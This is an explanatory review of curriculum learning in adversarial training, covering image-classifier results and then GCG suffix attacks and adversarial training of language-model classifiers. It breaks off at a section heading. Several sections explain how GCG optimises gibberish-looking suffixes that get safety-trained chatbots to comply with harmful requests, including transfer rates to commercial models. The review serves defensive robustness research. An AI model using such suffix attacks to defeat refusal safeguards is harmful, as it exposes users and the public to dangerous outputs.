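# Curriculum Learning in Adversarial Training of Language Models Against Gradient-Based Token Attacks

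## Adversarial training, suffix attacks and curricula

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the behaviour they want, and train the model on the pairs. For a chatbot, the failure is usually answering a dangerous request that it should refuse, and the input is a prompt that an algorithm has tuned to draw out that answer. Curriculum-based adversarial training orders the attacks by difficulty, training the model on weak ones before strong ones. Much of the controlled evidence on it comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Language models differ from image classifiers in several relevant ways, including the form of their input.

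### Tokens, gradients and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and then does arithmetic on those lists to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

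Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine the result of this arithmetic. A loss function measures how far the output is from what the developers want. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and each training step adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. If the parameters are instead held fixed, the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings shows which small changes to those embeddings would raise or lower the loss. A gradient-based token attack uses this second gradient to choose tokens that cause a wrong or unsafe output, so the attacker needs access to the internals of the model or a similar one.

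A model trained on large amounts of web text can produce harmful material, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. This safety training mostly works when a user asks for such material directly. Suffix attacks work because a few extra tokens that look like gibberish to a human reader can change whether the model refuses.

### The min-max objective

Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace adversarial training to Szegedy and colleagues, who trained neural networks on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. Others soon recast it as a contest between a training procedure and an adversary. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, working on image classifiers, gave the contest the form that most later work follows:

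$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad L_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, (x, y) is an input and its correct output from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. The attacker may add any change δ from the allowed set 𝒮 to the input. The loss L is high when the model's output on x + δ is far from y, and L_worst is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause.

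The inner maximum over δ is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed version of one input. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low on those worst versions. In practice the two alternate. The trainer freezes the model and attacks a batch of inputs, takes one gradient step on the parameters using the attacked batch, then attacks the next batch against the updated model.

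If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change to that input can raise the loss much. But training only estimates this maximum, using an attack that searches for it and may fall short, so a low training loss can result from either a robust model or a poor search. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) defines an attack's strength by how close it comes to the true maximum.

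On images, and on other continuous inputs, the usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

At step t, the attack takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. (PGD is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss.) The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the allowed set to that set. For images, the set usually has a perturbation radius ε, the most any pixel may change. A common choice for small colour photographs is 8 on a brightness scale of 255. A single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

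Mądry and colleagues found PGD surprisingly dependable. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and restarting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image produced similar final losses. They could not rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss, but gradient methods did not find one.

### Suffix attacks

Search over text is much harder. A suffix attack appends a string of optimised tokens to the user's unchanged request. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request. It minimises −log p(t | request + suffix), where t is that affirmative opening. Zou and colleagues targeted the opening because a request has many possible harmful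 answers, so no single answer can serve as the target, and because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

The search changes one token at a time. The gradient suggests replacements that might lower the loss, and the attack runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. These runs take up most of the computation, and they are hard to avoid because tokens can't change by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Nothing lies "in between" two tokens, as the same researchers put it in a plain-language account, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so its suggestions are guesses that the attacker has to check. The attacker can't try every suffix either, since with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, as in the Llama models, a ten-token suffix has roughly 10⁴⁵ possible values. *Efficient Adversarial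 Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single GCG attack requires hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

The method nonetheless worked where earlier automatic searches had mostly failed. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot, Zou and colleagues got the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, GCG's closest predecessor. Suffixes tuned on open models also transferred to commercial chatbots of the time, succeeding in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

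The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, but this definition doesn't specify exactly what to count. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with language models that they had converted into text classifiers. They counted only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, because the attack might not have caused mistakes on the others. For written replies, they used a second language model as judge and also excluded prompts that the model answered without any attack.

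An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against the small chat model Qwen2.5-0.5B and scored the replies in two ways. The success rate was 93.3% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 62.6% when they used GPT-4o as the judge. A ten-point gap between two defences therefore means little if their developers used different judges.

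### Training on tokens or on embeddings

The min-max objective needs some changes before it fits a chatbot. The attacker wants one particular harmful reply, rather than any error as with a classifier, so the inner search raises the probability of that reply. The training loss also needs more terms. Mazeika and colleagues developed a version for a method called R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues adapted it. One term raises the probability of a safe answer to the attacked prompt, another lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and a third trains the model on ordinary conversations. Mazeika and colleagues found the third term necessary because a model can satisfy the first two by refusing everything.

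R2D2 runs GCG inside the training loop, which is slow even with shortcuts such as refreshing each attack only once every several training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues instead leave the prompt's tokens unchanged and let the attack shift each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, by up to a radius ε in any direction. Gradient steps work well in this continuous space, and ten steps per attack were enough in their experiments. By their count, training with R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as their method.

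Continuous adversarial training trains a model against shifted embeddings. Its weakness is that a shifted embedding generally corresponds to no token, so no user could type it. Xhonneux and colleagues report that this training nevertheless helps against real suffixes, and *MixAT* (2025) combines both kinds of attack in training.

To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weight matrices and learns a correction to each one, formed by multiplying two much narrower matrices. The corrections have far fewer parameters than the original matrices, so a large model can be trained on modest hardware.

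### Curricula and the case for them

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea of a curriculum its name in machine learning and a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of training examples z that the model should finally master. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on a reweighted version:

$$Q_{\lambda}(z) \propto W_{\lambda}(z)\,P(z)$$

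The weights W are higher for easy examples at first. No weight ever falls, and the variety of the examples (the entropy of Q) rises throughout. At λ = 1 every weight is 1, so the model trains on the full distribution.

Bengio and colleagues took their rationale from continuation methods in optimisation, which first minimise a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually remove the smoothing. The smoothed problem leads the search into a good region that it might have missed from a random start. In one test, a small network learning to sort drawings into rectangles, ellipses and triangles did best when it spent the first half of its training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. This network had seen more examples than the one trained without a curriculum, so Bengio and colleagues trained another on both sets together, and it still did significantly worse than the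 network with the curriculum. Few later experiments on adversarial curricula can be interpreted without a similar control.

The definition fits adversarial training only loosely, since it reweights a fixed set of examples, whereas an attack creates new ones. In *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020) give a broader description that fits better, in which a curriculum needs a measure of difficulty and a scheduler that determines when difficulty rises. A fixed schedule raises it at set points, such as every ten passes through the data. A progress-based schedule raises it according to the model's performance, as when Cai and colleagues move to a stronger attack once accuracy against the current one has stopped improving. Bengio and colleagues set their own pace arbitrarily but had already suggested the alternative of keeping the learner on examples "neither too easy nor too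 hard".

One argument for using a curriculum in adversarial training is that strong attacks may disrupt learning if they come too early. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that the strongest attacked images land among the ordinary images of another class, so an image classifier has to fit contradictory data. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with the one-step attack instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs (passes through the data) and ended with a more robust model. It is uncertain how far this carries over to chatbots. Cai and colleagues, for instance, start from a network with random parameters, while Xhonneux and colleagues start from models that already write fluently and follow instructions. The early phase that needs protecting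 may therefore be largely over before adversarial training of a chatbot begins.

There is also evidence from language models for the other argument, that a model learns little from weak attacks late in training. Howe and colleagues trained text classifiers against GCG in rounds, generating new attacks on the current model each time. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. At that point more than four attacks in five fail, and the few that succeed are the main source of anything new to learn. The model was still learning, since further rounds brought the rate below 5%. Clearer evidence comes from their experiment training models against suffixes of random tokens and then testing them with GCG. The success rate against small models dropped from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less.

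Developers can make adversarial training harder in several ways, which affect different parts of the min-max objective. Running more search steps in PGD or GCG brings the attack closer to the inner maximum without changing the set of allowed perturbations, 𝒮. A larger perturbation radius expands 𝒮, as does a longer suffix, which gives the attacker more tokens to control. Choosing harder examples changes the data distribution 𝒟, since some requests are harder for a model to refuse at any attack strength. Results for one of these measures of difficulty may not hold for another.

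### Order, content and compute

When a curriculum outperforms ordinary adversarial training, the order of the attacks is only one possible reason. A curriculum that starts with one search step and ends with ten also trains the model on weak attacks that a constant ten-step run would never include. It also uses less compute per example in the early stages, and the trainer may use the leftover compute for more training. The central question is whether the order of attacks matters at all, or only the choice of attacks and the compute used for them.

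Research on curricula without attacks gives reason to doubt that ordering examples by difficulty helps. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers with examples in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. On the standard benchmarks, all three did about equally well, and the small benefit they saw came from letting the training set grow over time, whatever the order. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or when many labels were wrong. The benefit in short training could matter for chatbots, because token attacks take so much compute that adversarial training runs are kept short.

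Fine-tuning experiments on language models show order making a difference, but not always the same one. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports that order alone could substantially change results in mathematical reasoning with the data and budget fixed. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the same training budget under three schedules:

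| Task | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, half the examples random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| Mathematical reasoning (iGSM) | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Writing code (KodCode) | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

Each schedule performed best on one of the three tasks. Ding and Ye explain this pattern by transfer between levels of difficulty. They compute the ratio gᵢᵀgⱼ / gᵢᵀgᵢ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the loss on levels i and j. A value of 1 means that a training step on level j lowers the loss on level i as much as a step on level i does, and a negative value means that it raises the loss on level i. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving performance on the easy ones, so training could end on hard puzzles alone without hurting that performance. This transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks. The same reasoning suggests that a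 curriculum of attacks will work only if training against strong attacks preserves what the model learned from weak ones.

Order may also affect the reliability of training more than its best result. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), where language models learned to write neural network designs, random order matched the curriculum's best score in most comparisons. But its results varied more from epoch to epoch, and at one point none of the model's fifteen designs worked.

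None of these experiments involves an attacker, and adding one makes a random-order control harder to set up. Wu and colleagues could shuffle a fixed set of pictures, but in adversarial training each attack targets the model as it is at that moment, so attacked prompts reused in a different order would no longer fit the model. The trainer can instead shuffle the attack strengths, running the same number of one-step, five-step and ten-step attacks with the same total compute, in rising order in one run and in random order in another.

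## Increasing the number of attack steps: results from image classifiers

Early curricula for adversarial training raised the number of search steps in the attack. Researchers developed them between 2018 and 2020 on image classifiers, not language models, mostly using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual CIFAR-10 test uses a perturbation radius of 8, and the score is the percentage of attacked test images that the network still classifies correctly.

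### The step curriculum

Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image at full strength from the first batch. When Cai and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They concluded that the network was overfitting and should be trained on weaker attacks first.

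Their attack, PGD(k), starts at the original image and takes k steps of size ε/k. The steps add up to at most ε, so the attack can't leave the allowed set. Raising k makes the steps shorter, which lets the attack correct its direction more often and usually reach a higher loss.

The curriculum consists of lessons numbered from 0 to K, where K is 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Lesson l has three parts:

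1. Train for one epoch on images attacked with PGD(l). In lesson 0 the images are clean.
2. Attack a separate validation set with every version of PGD from 0 to l steps, and count the images that the network classifies correctly under all of them.
3. If that count has not risen for ten epochs, restore the parameters that scored best and go on to lesson l + 1. Otherwise, train for another epoch.

Cai and colleagues added two techniques to this basic procedure. The first, batch mixing, divides each training batch equally among attacks with 0, 1, …, l steps. They introduced it because networks lost accuracy against weaker attacks as the lessons went on. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 network reached almost 100% accuracy against PGD(6) by the end of lesson 7, but this fell below 10% after lesson 9.

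This forgetting is odd because PGD(6) and PGD(9) search the same set of allowed changes, so a network that could withstand the worst change in that set would withstand both attacks. The network seems instead to have learned to classify the particular images that each attack produces, and to have lost this ability when those images stopped appearing in training.

The other technique is quantisation, which rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels (4 bits) before the network processes the image. Cai and colleagues applied it only at test time. Each level covers about 16 points of the brightness scale, so a change of 8 can at most push a pixel into a neighbouring level. They argued that rounding leaves the attacker so few distinct images that strong and weak attacks will often produce the same one, so training on weak attacks is enough. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and even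 if each could take only two levels, the attacker would still have 2³⁰⁷² images to choose from.

They measured what they called empirical worst-case accuracy, which counts a test image as correct only if every attack on it fails. The attacks were 13 versions of PGD, ranging from 1 to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and black-box attacks prepared on a substitute network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, the curriculum with both additions scored 65.93%, compared with 45.39% for ordinary adversarial training. With DenseNet-161, the scores were 69.27% and 46.18%. Clean accuracy for ResNet-50 was 88.49%, about six points lower than without any adversarial training.

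### Separating the curriculum from its additions

Twenty points is a very large gain, but the curriculum was only one of three changes. Cai and colleagues also tested the components separately and in combination, with these worst-case accuracies for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Without quantisation | With quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Batch mixing, no curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
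| Curriculum, no batch mixing | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without quantisation, the curriculum made the network less robust than ordinary adversarial training did. On its own it scored about four points lower, and with batch mixing it failed almost completely.

Batch mixing worked as intended. Against PGD with seven steps or fewer, the range used in the lessons, it raised the curriculum-trained network's accuracy from 67.48% to 73.36%, compared with 45.78% for ordinary adversarial training. When the test included other attacks, the curriculum-trained network's accuracy fell to 2.85%, while ordinary adversarial training lost less than half a point. The network had overfitted to the training attack, learning to withstand short PGD attacks but not better searches of the same set of allowed perturbations. Cai and colleagues pointed out that more lessons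 would not solve the problem, since an attacker can always take more steps than the longest attack used in training.

Ordinary adversarial training can overfit to its attack too. On SVHN, Cai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-161 that scored 88% against PGD(10), the attack used in training, but 9% against PGD(50) and 5% against PGD(100). They therefore selected an earlier version of the network with the best validation accuracy against the full set of attacks, which scored 40.38%. In their curriculum, they chose which parameters to keep at each lesson using only the attacks introduced so far, so it lacked this safeguard. This difference, rather than the order of the attacks, may explain some of the curriculum's deficit in the left-hand column.

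Batch mixing without a curriculum is the closest these experiments come to a random-order control, since the network trains on every attack strength from the start. Compared with this baseline, increasing the strength gradually lowered accuracy by about 36 points without quantisation and raised it by 26 points with quantisation. The comparison isn't exact, because the mix of attacks and the compute differ as well as the order. The benefit also varied greatly between networks. On SVHN with quantisation and mixing, adding the curriculum raised accuracy from 72.67% to 75.66% for ResNet-50, and from 41.88% to 74.58% for DenseNet-161.

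Early stopping, which means keeping the network from its best epoch, is a simpler remedy for the falling test curve that prompted the method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found the same pattern across several image datasets and called it robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under a ten-step attack reached its minimum, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step) and rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Early stopping matched the gains from virtually all the recent refinements of adversarial training. In this case the network overfits to its training images, so it does worse on new images even though the attack stays the same. More data also helps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that with 20 million computer-generated images added to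 CIFAR-10, the best network came at the end of training and early stopping mattered much less.

### Whether rounding hid the gradients

Quantisation raised the score of the network trained with the curriculum and batch mixing from 2.85% to 65.93% without further training. Rounding may have removed most of the changes that fooled the network, or those changes may still have existed and the attacks failed to find them.

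Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain how an attack can fail in this way. Rounding is a staircase function. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and at the edge of a stair it doesn't exist. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. An attacker can get around this by using the rounded image to compute the network's output, but treating the rounding as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

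$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

Here g is the rounding and f is the network. The approximation is good enough to guide the attack because g(x) is close to x. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven depended on hidden gradients. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the defeated methods, thermometer encoding, also converts pixel values to discrete levels. Without adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% under attack.

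Cai and colleagues acknowledged that others had easily broken quantisation used alone, but they describe no version of PGD adapted to the rounding in their own tests. Their black-box attacks offer some check because they don't need gradients from the defended network, though attacks prepared on one network are usually weaker against another. *SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) later compared several curricula for image classifiers but left out Cai and colleagues' method, partly because the non-differentiable rounding made a fair evaluation difficult. It reported that the method suffered from hidden gradients but gave no accuracy under an adapted attack, so these experiments don't show how much of the 65.93% would remain under one.

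If rounding had blocked gradient attacks altogether, as the simplest version of this explanation assumes, it should also have protected the network trained with ordinary adversarial training. That network gained less than one point in the table, so the attacks evidently still worked despite the rounding. Perhaps the curriculum-trained network was vulnerable mainly to very fine adjustments, which rounding erases unless the attack accounts for it. In either case, the apparent benefit of the curriculum depends on attacks that did not account for the rounding.

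Later summaries sometimes omit this context. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists the 69.27% as accuracy against seven-step PGD, though it was a worst-case score. It places this figure next to 42.40% and 49.86% for two other curriculum methods without noting that one of the three methods rounded its test images.

### Measuring how close an attack is to the maximum

Wang and colleagues rejected the idea that more steps reliably make a stronger attack, since extra steps can overshoot a maximum and end at a lower loss. They proposed measuring directly how much a search has left to gain. Their first-order stationary condition gives each attacked image x′ a score:

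$$c(x') = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x-x',\,g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x^0,\,g\rangle, \qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)$$

The original image is x⁰, and g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. The angle brackets multiply the matching entries of two lists and add the results, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. To raise the loss as fast as the gradient allows, an attacker would move every pixel of the original image by the limit ε in the direction given by the gradient, for a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₁. The last term subtracts the part of that rise the attack has already obtained.

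Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 1, and the gradient is (2, −1). An attack that has raised the first pixel by 1 and left the second unchanged scores 3 − 2 = 1. If it also lowers the second pixel by 1 and the gradient stays the same, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. A score of zero means either that every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient or that the gradient is zero.

Wang and colleagues checked the score on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the test images with ten-step PGD and sorted them into 20 groups by score. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the score approached zero. The score is more consistent across images than the loss, which levels off at very different values for different images. But the score measures only local progress. It can't be used to detect gradient masking, because an attack stuck on a flat region with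 low loss also scores zero.

The number of steps was a poor predictor of this score. In a network trained with the step curriculum, scores varied widely among images attacked with the same number of steps. In ordinary adversarial training with steps of size ε/6, going from 10 to 40 steps barely changed the network's robustness. Twelve steps of that size are already enough to cross the allowed set from one side to the other. Step size mattered more. With 20 steps per attack, networks trained with steps of ε/2 or ε/4 were the most robust.

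Their own curriculum, which they called dynamic adversarial training, therefore sets a target for the score instead of the number of steps. At epoch t the target is

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\;0\right)$$

The CIFAR-10 run lasted 120 epochs and used c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100. The target starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 by epoch 50, and stays at zero from epoch 100. PGD takes up to ten steps on each image but stops early once the image's score reaches the target, so the number of steps can differ between images even though the target follows a fixed schedule.

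Wang and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the loss, that adversarial training converges to within an error that depends on how precisely the attack solves the inner maximization. This supports using slightly imperfect attacks but doesn't favour a curriculum, because the error bound is tightest when the attack is as precise as possible throughout training. Any evidence that starting with weak attacks helps therefore has to come from the experiments.

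They retested the step curriculum alongside their own method. Their description of the step curriculum mentions only the rising number of steps, with no reference to batch mixing or quantisation. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for the small network and for WideResNet, a much larger one:

| Network and training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
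| Small, step curriculum | 72.40% | 50.47% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Small, dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 87.30% | 56.10% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| WideResNet, step curriculum | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

C&W is a 30-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss function. On the small network, the step curriculum made almost no difference against 20-step PGD, and its main benefit was a six-point rise in clean accuracy. On WideResNet, it lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and accuracy against C&W by more than four. The dynamic method improved robustness on both networks, by two to three points against 20-step PGD and by less than one point against C&W.

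Wang and colleagues also cited black-box attacks as evidence that both curricula helped. Under 20-step attacks transferred from another network, the small network's accuracy was 65.60% with ordinary adversarial training, 71.13% with the step curriculum and 72.02% with the dynamic method. But each figure is within 1.3 points of the same network's accuracy on clean images, so the transferred attacks had little effect and the gaps mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy.

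### Stopping each attack soon after it succeeds

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, friendly adversarial training, which needs no schedule. After each PGD step, the algorithm checks whether the network misclassifies the image. Once it does, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the network keeps classifying the image correctly, the attack continues to its usual maximum, such as ten steps. Setting τ to 0 trains the network on the first misclassified version found, while setting τ to the maximum gives ordinary adversarial training.

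This changes the objective as well as the search. Friendly adversarial training looks for the lowest loss among the versions that the network gets wrong by at least a small margin. If it finds none, it looks for the highest loss, as ordinary adversarial training does. The aim is to keep attacked images from landing among those of another class. In a two-class experiment, Zhang and colleagues plotted the activity of a later layer in a small network. Full 20-step attacks thoroughly mixed the two classes, while attacks that stopped at the first error left them largely separate.

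The method behaves like a curriculum in which the number of attack steps adjusts to the network's progress. One or two steps may be enough to fool the network early in training, but the attack needs more as the network improves. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradient computations per image rose during training but stayed below the fixed number used in ordinary adversarial training, so the method also saved compute. As they raised τ from 0 to 3, clean accuracy kept falling, while robustness stopped improving at about τ = 2.

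In Zhang and colleagues' main result, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with friendly adversarial training reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy against C&W was nearly the same, at 46.82% and 46.80%. At the standard radius, friendly adversarial training therefore improved clean accuracy by about two points with no measured loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for ordinary adversarial training and the other two curricula from Wang and colleagues' article rather than retraining those networks.

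### Retests under common conditions

Copying results from earlier work is risky in this field because small details of training have large effects. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings used in about twenty methods for CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues had trained for 300 epochs and Wang and colleagues for 120, with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Pang and colleagues found that a slight change in weight decay could lower accuracy under attack by more than seven points. Neither the dynamic nor the friendly method improved on ordinary adversarial training by that much at the standard radius, except against the weak one-step attack.

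Pang and colleagues then tested the friendly stopping rule on a ResNet-18, keeping all other settings the same and raising τ by one at two points in training. With increases at epochs 40 and 70, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.52%, while accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 53.58% to 52.65%. Against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to resist than PGD, accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.60%. Two other timings gave similar results. Friendly adversarial training thus traded some robustness for clean accuracy, and testing with PGD alone would have missed about half of the loss in robustness. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) suggests this may be because such methods produce training images too closely tailored to PGD.

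Sitawarin and colleagues also used AutoAttack when they retested the dynamic method, and they applied early stopping to every network. They compared it with a curriculum of their own, P-SAT, which stops an attack once the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the right class by a margin λ. The margin rises to 1 during training, and at that point the attack runs in full. They tested WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where they let the attack change each pixel by up to 45% of the full brightness range:

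| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.18% | 49.72% | 11.22% | 11.22% |
| Dynamic | 86.72% | 45.38% | 97.98% | 65.71% |
| P-SAT | 86.84% | 50.75% | 97.87% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-10 the dynamic method went from being ahead to being more than four points behind. P-SAT was one point better than ordinary adversarial training on this network and slightly worse on a smaller one (44.54% against 45.19%). These differences are small enough that the choice of settings matters.

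The MNIST result is much stronger evidence for a gradual start. With ordinary adversarial training, the network gave the same output for every image, and its accuracy was close to random guessing. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimisers, learning rates and random seeds, but no combination produced a working network once the allowed change reached 35% of the brightness range. Networks trained with either curriculum did learn. When full-strength attacks stop a network from learning anything, weaker attacks at the start can make training possible. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, ordinary adversarial training already works, so a curriculum can improve on it much less.

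Other researchers adopted rising step counts mainly to save compute. *Amata* (2020) describes a method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps and was effective on datasets as large as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. The method in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trains image classifiers on one-step attacks for the first 70 epochs, then switches to PGD for fewer than ten. The reasoning is that an untrained network fails against almost any attack, so a strong attack early in training takes more compute but is no more useful. By this reasoning, a step curriculum is worthwhile if it produces a network that is about as robust with less computation.

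## Increasing the number of search steps in language model training

Researchers have tested increasing the number of search steps during training much less on language models than on image classifiers. In the main example, Howe and colleagues increased the GCG search from 8 to 64 iterations over the course of adversarial training. A GCG iteration is the counterpart of a PGD step on an image.

All the models trained this way were classifiers. Each was built from Pythia, a family of open models in ten sizes, or Qwen2.5, by replacing the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary with one that chooses between two labels. With this change, the Pythia models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more harmless of two chatbot conversations and checking whether two passwords match. These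 training experiments did not measure whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

### The training loop

Training starts from a classifier that already performs its task well after three epochs on 20,000 clean examples. In each round, GCG attacks 200 of those examples by adding a ten-token suffix optimised against the current model, and the attacked versions go into a pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data.

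At most 800 of the 1,000 examples come from the pool. In the first round the pool holds only 200 attacks, so the model trains on those and 800 clean examples. The share of attacked examples rises from 20% to 80% by the fourth round and stays there. Howe and colleagues don't describe this increase as a curriculum, but it also makes the early rounds easier, and its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the longer searches.

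From the fifth round on, the pool holds more attacks than the model can use, and the sampling favours recent attacks with a high loss. Howe and colleagues rank the attacks by loss and by recency, average the two ranks to get rᵢ, and give each attack a weight of exp(0.005 rᵢ). A drop of 140 places in average rank halves the weight. An attack from the previous round ranks 200 places lower for recency than a new one. If the two have the same loss rank, the older attack's average rank is 100 places lower and its weight is about 40% smaller.

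The recent attacks also came from the longest searches, so this weighting moves training further towards strong attacks while keeping some weak ones. Batch mixing in the step curriculum for images had a similar purpose, but it generated new weak attacks against the current network, whereas the old suffixes in this pool were generated against earlier versions of the model.

### The schedule and the reason for it

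The number of GCG iterations k in round r of R rounds is

$$k = k_{\mathrm{start}} + \frac{r}{R}\,(k_{\mathrm{end}} - k_{\mathrm{start}})$$

with k_start = 8 and k_end = 64. Pythia models with about a billion parameters trained for eight rounds, so the search lengthens by seven iterations each time:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising schedule | 15 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 43 | 50 | 57 | 64 | 316 |
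| Constant 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 512 |

The rising schedule needs 38% fewer iterations than a constant 64.

Howe and colleagues introduced the rising schedule because a model trained against attacks of a fixed strength becomes so robust to them that they hardly ever succeed in the later rounds. This is a good reason not to stay at 8 iterations throughout, but a constant 64 would also supply strong attacks in the last rounds. The schedule's clear advantage over a constant 64 is that it uses less compute. Howe and colleagues don't argue that strong attacks would disrupt early training, which was the main argument for curricula on images.

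### What a GCG iteration costs

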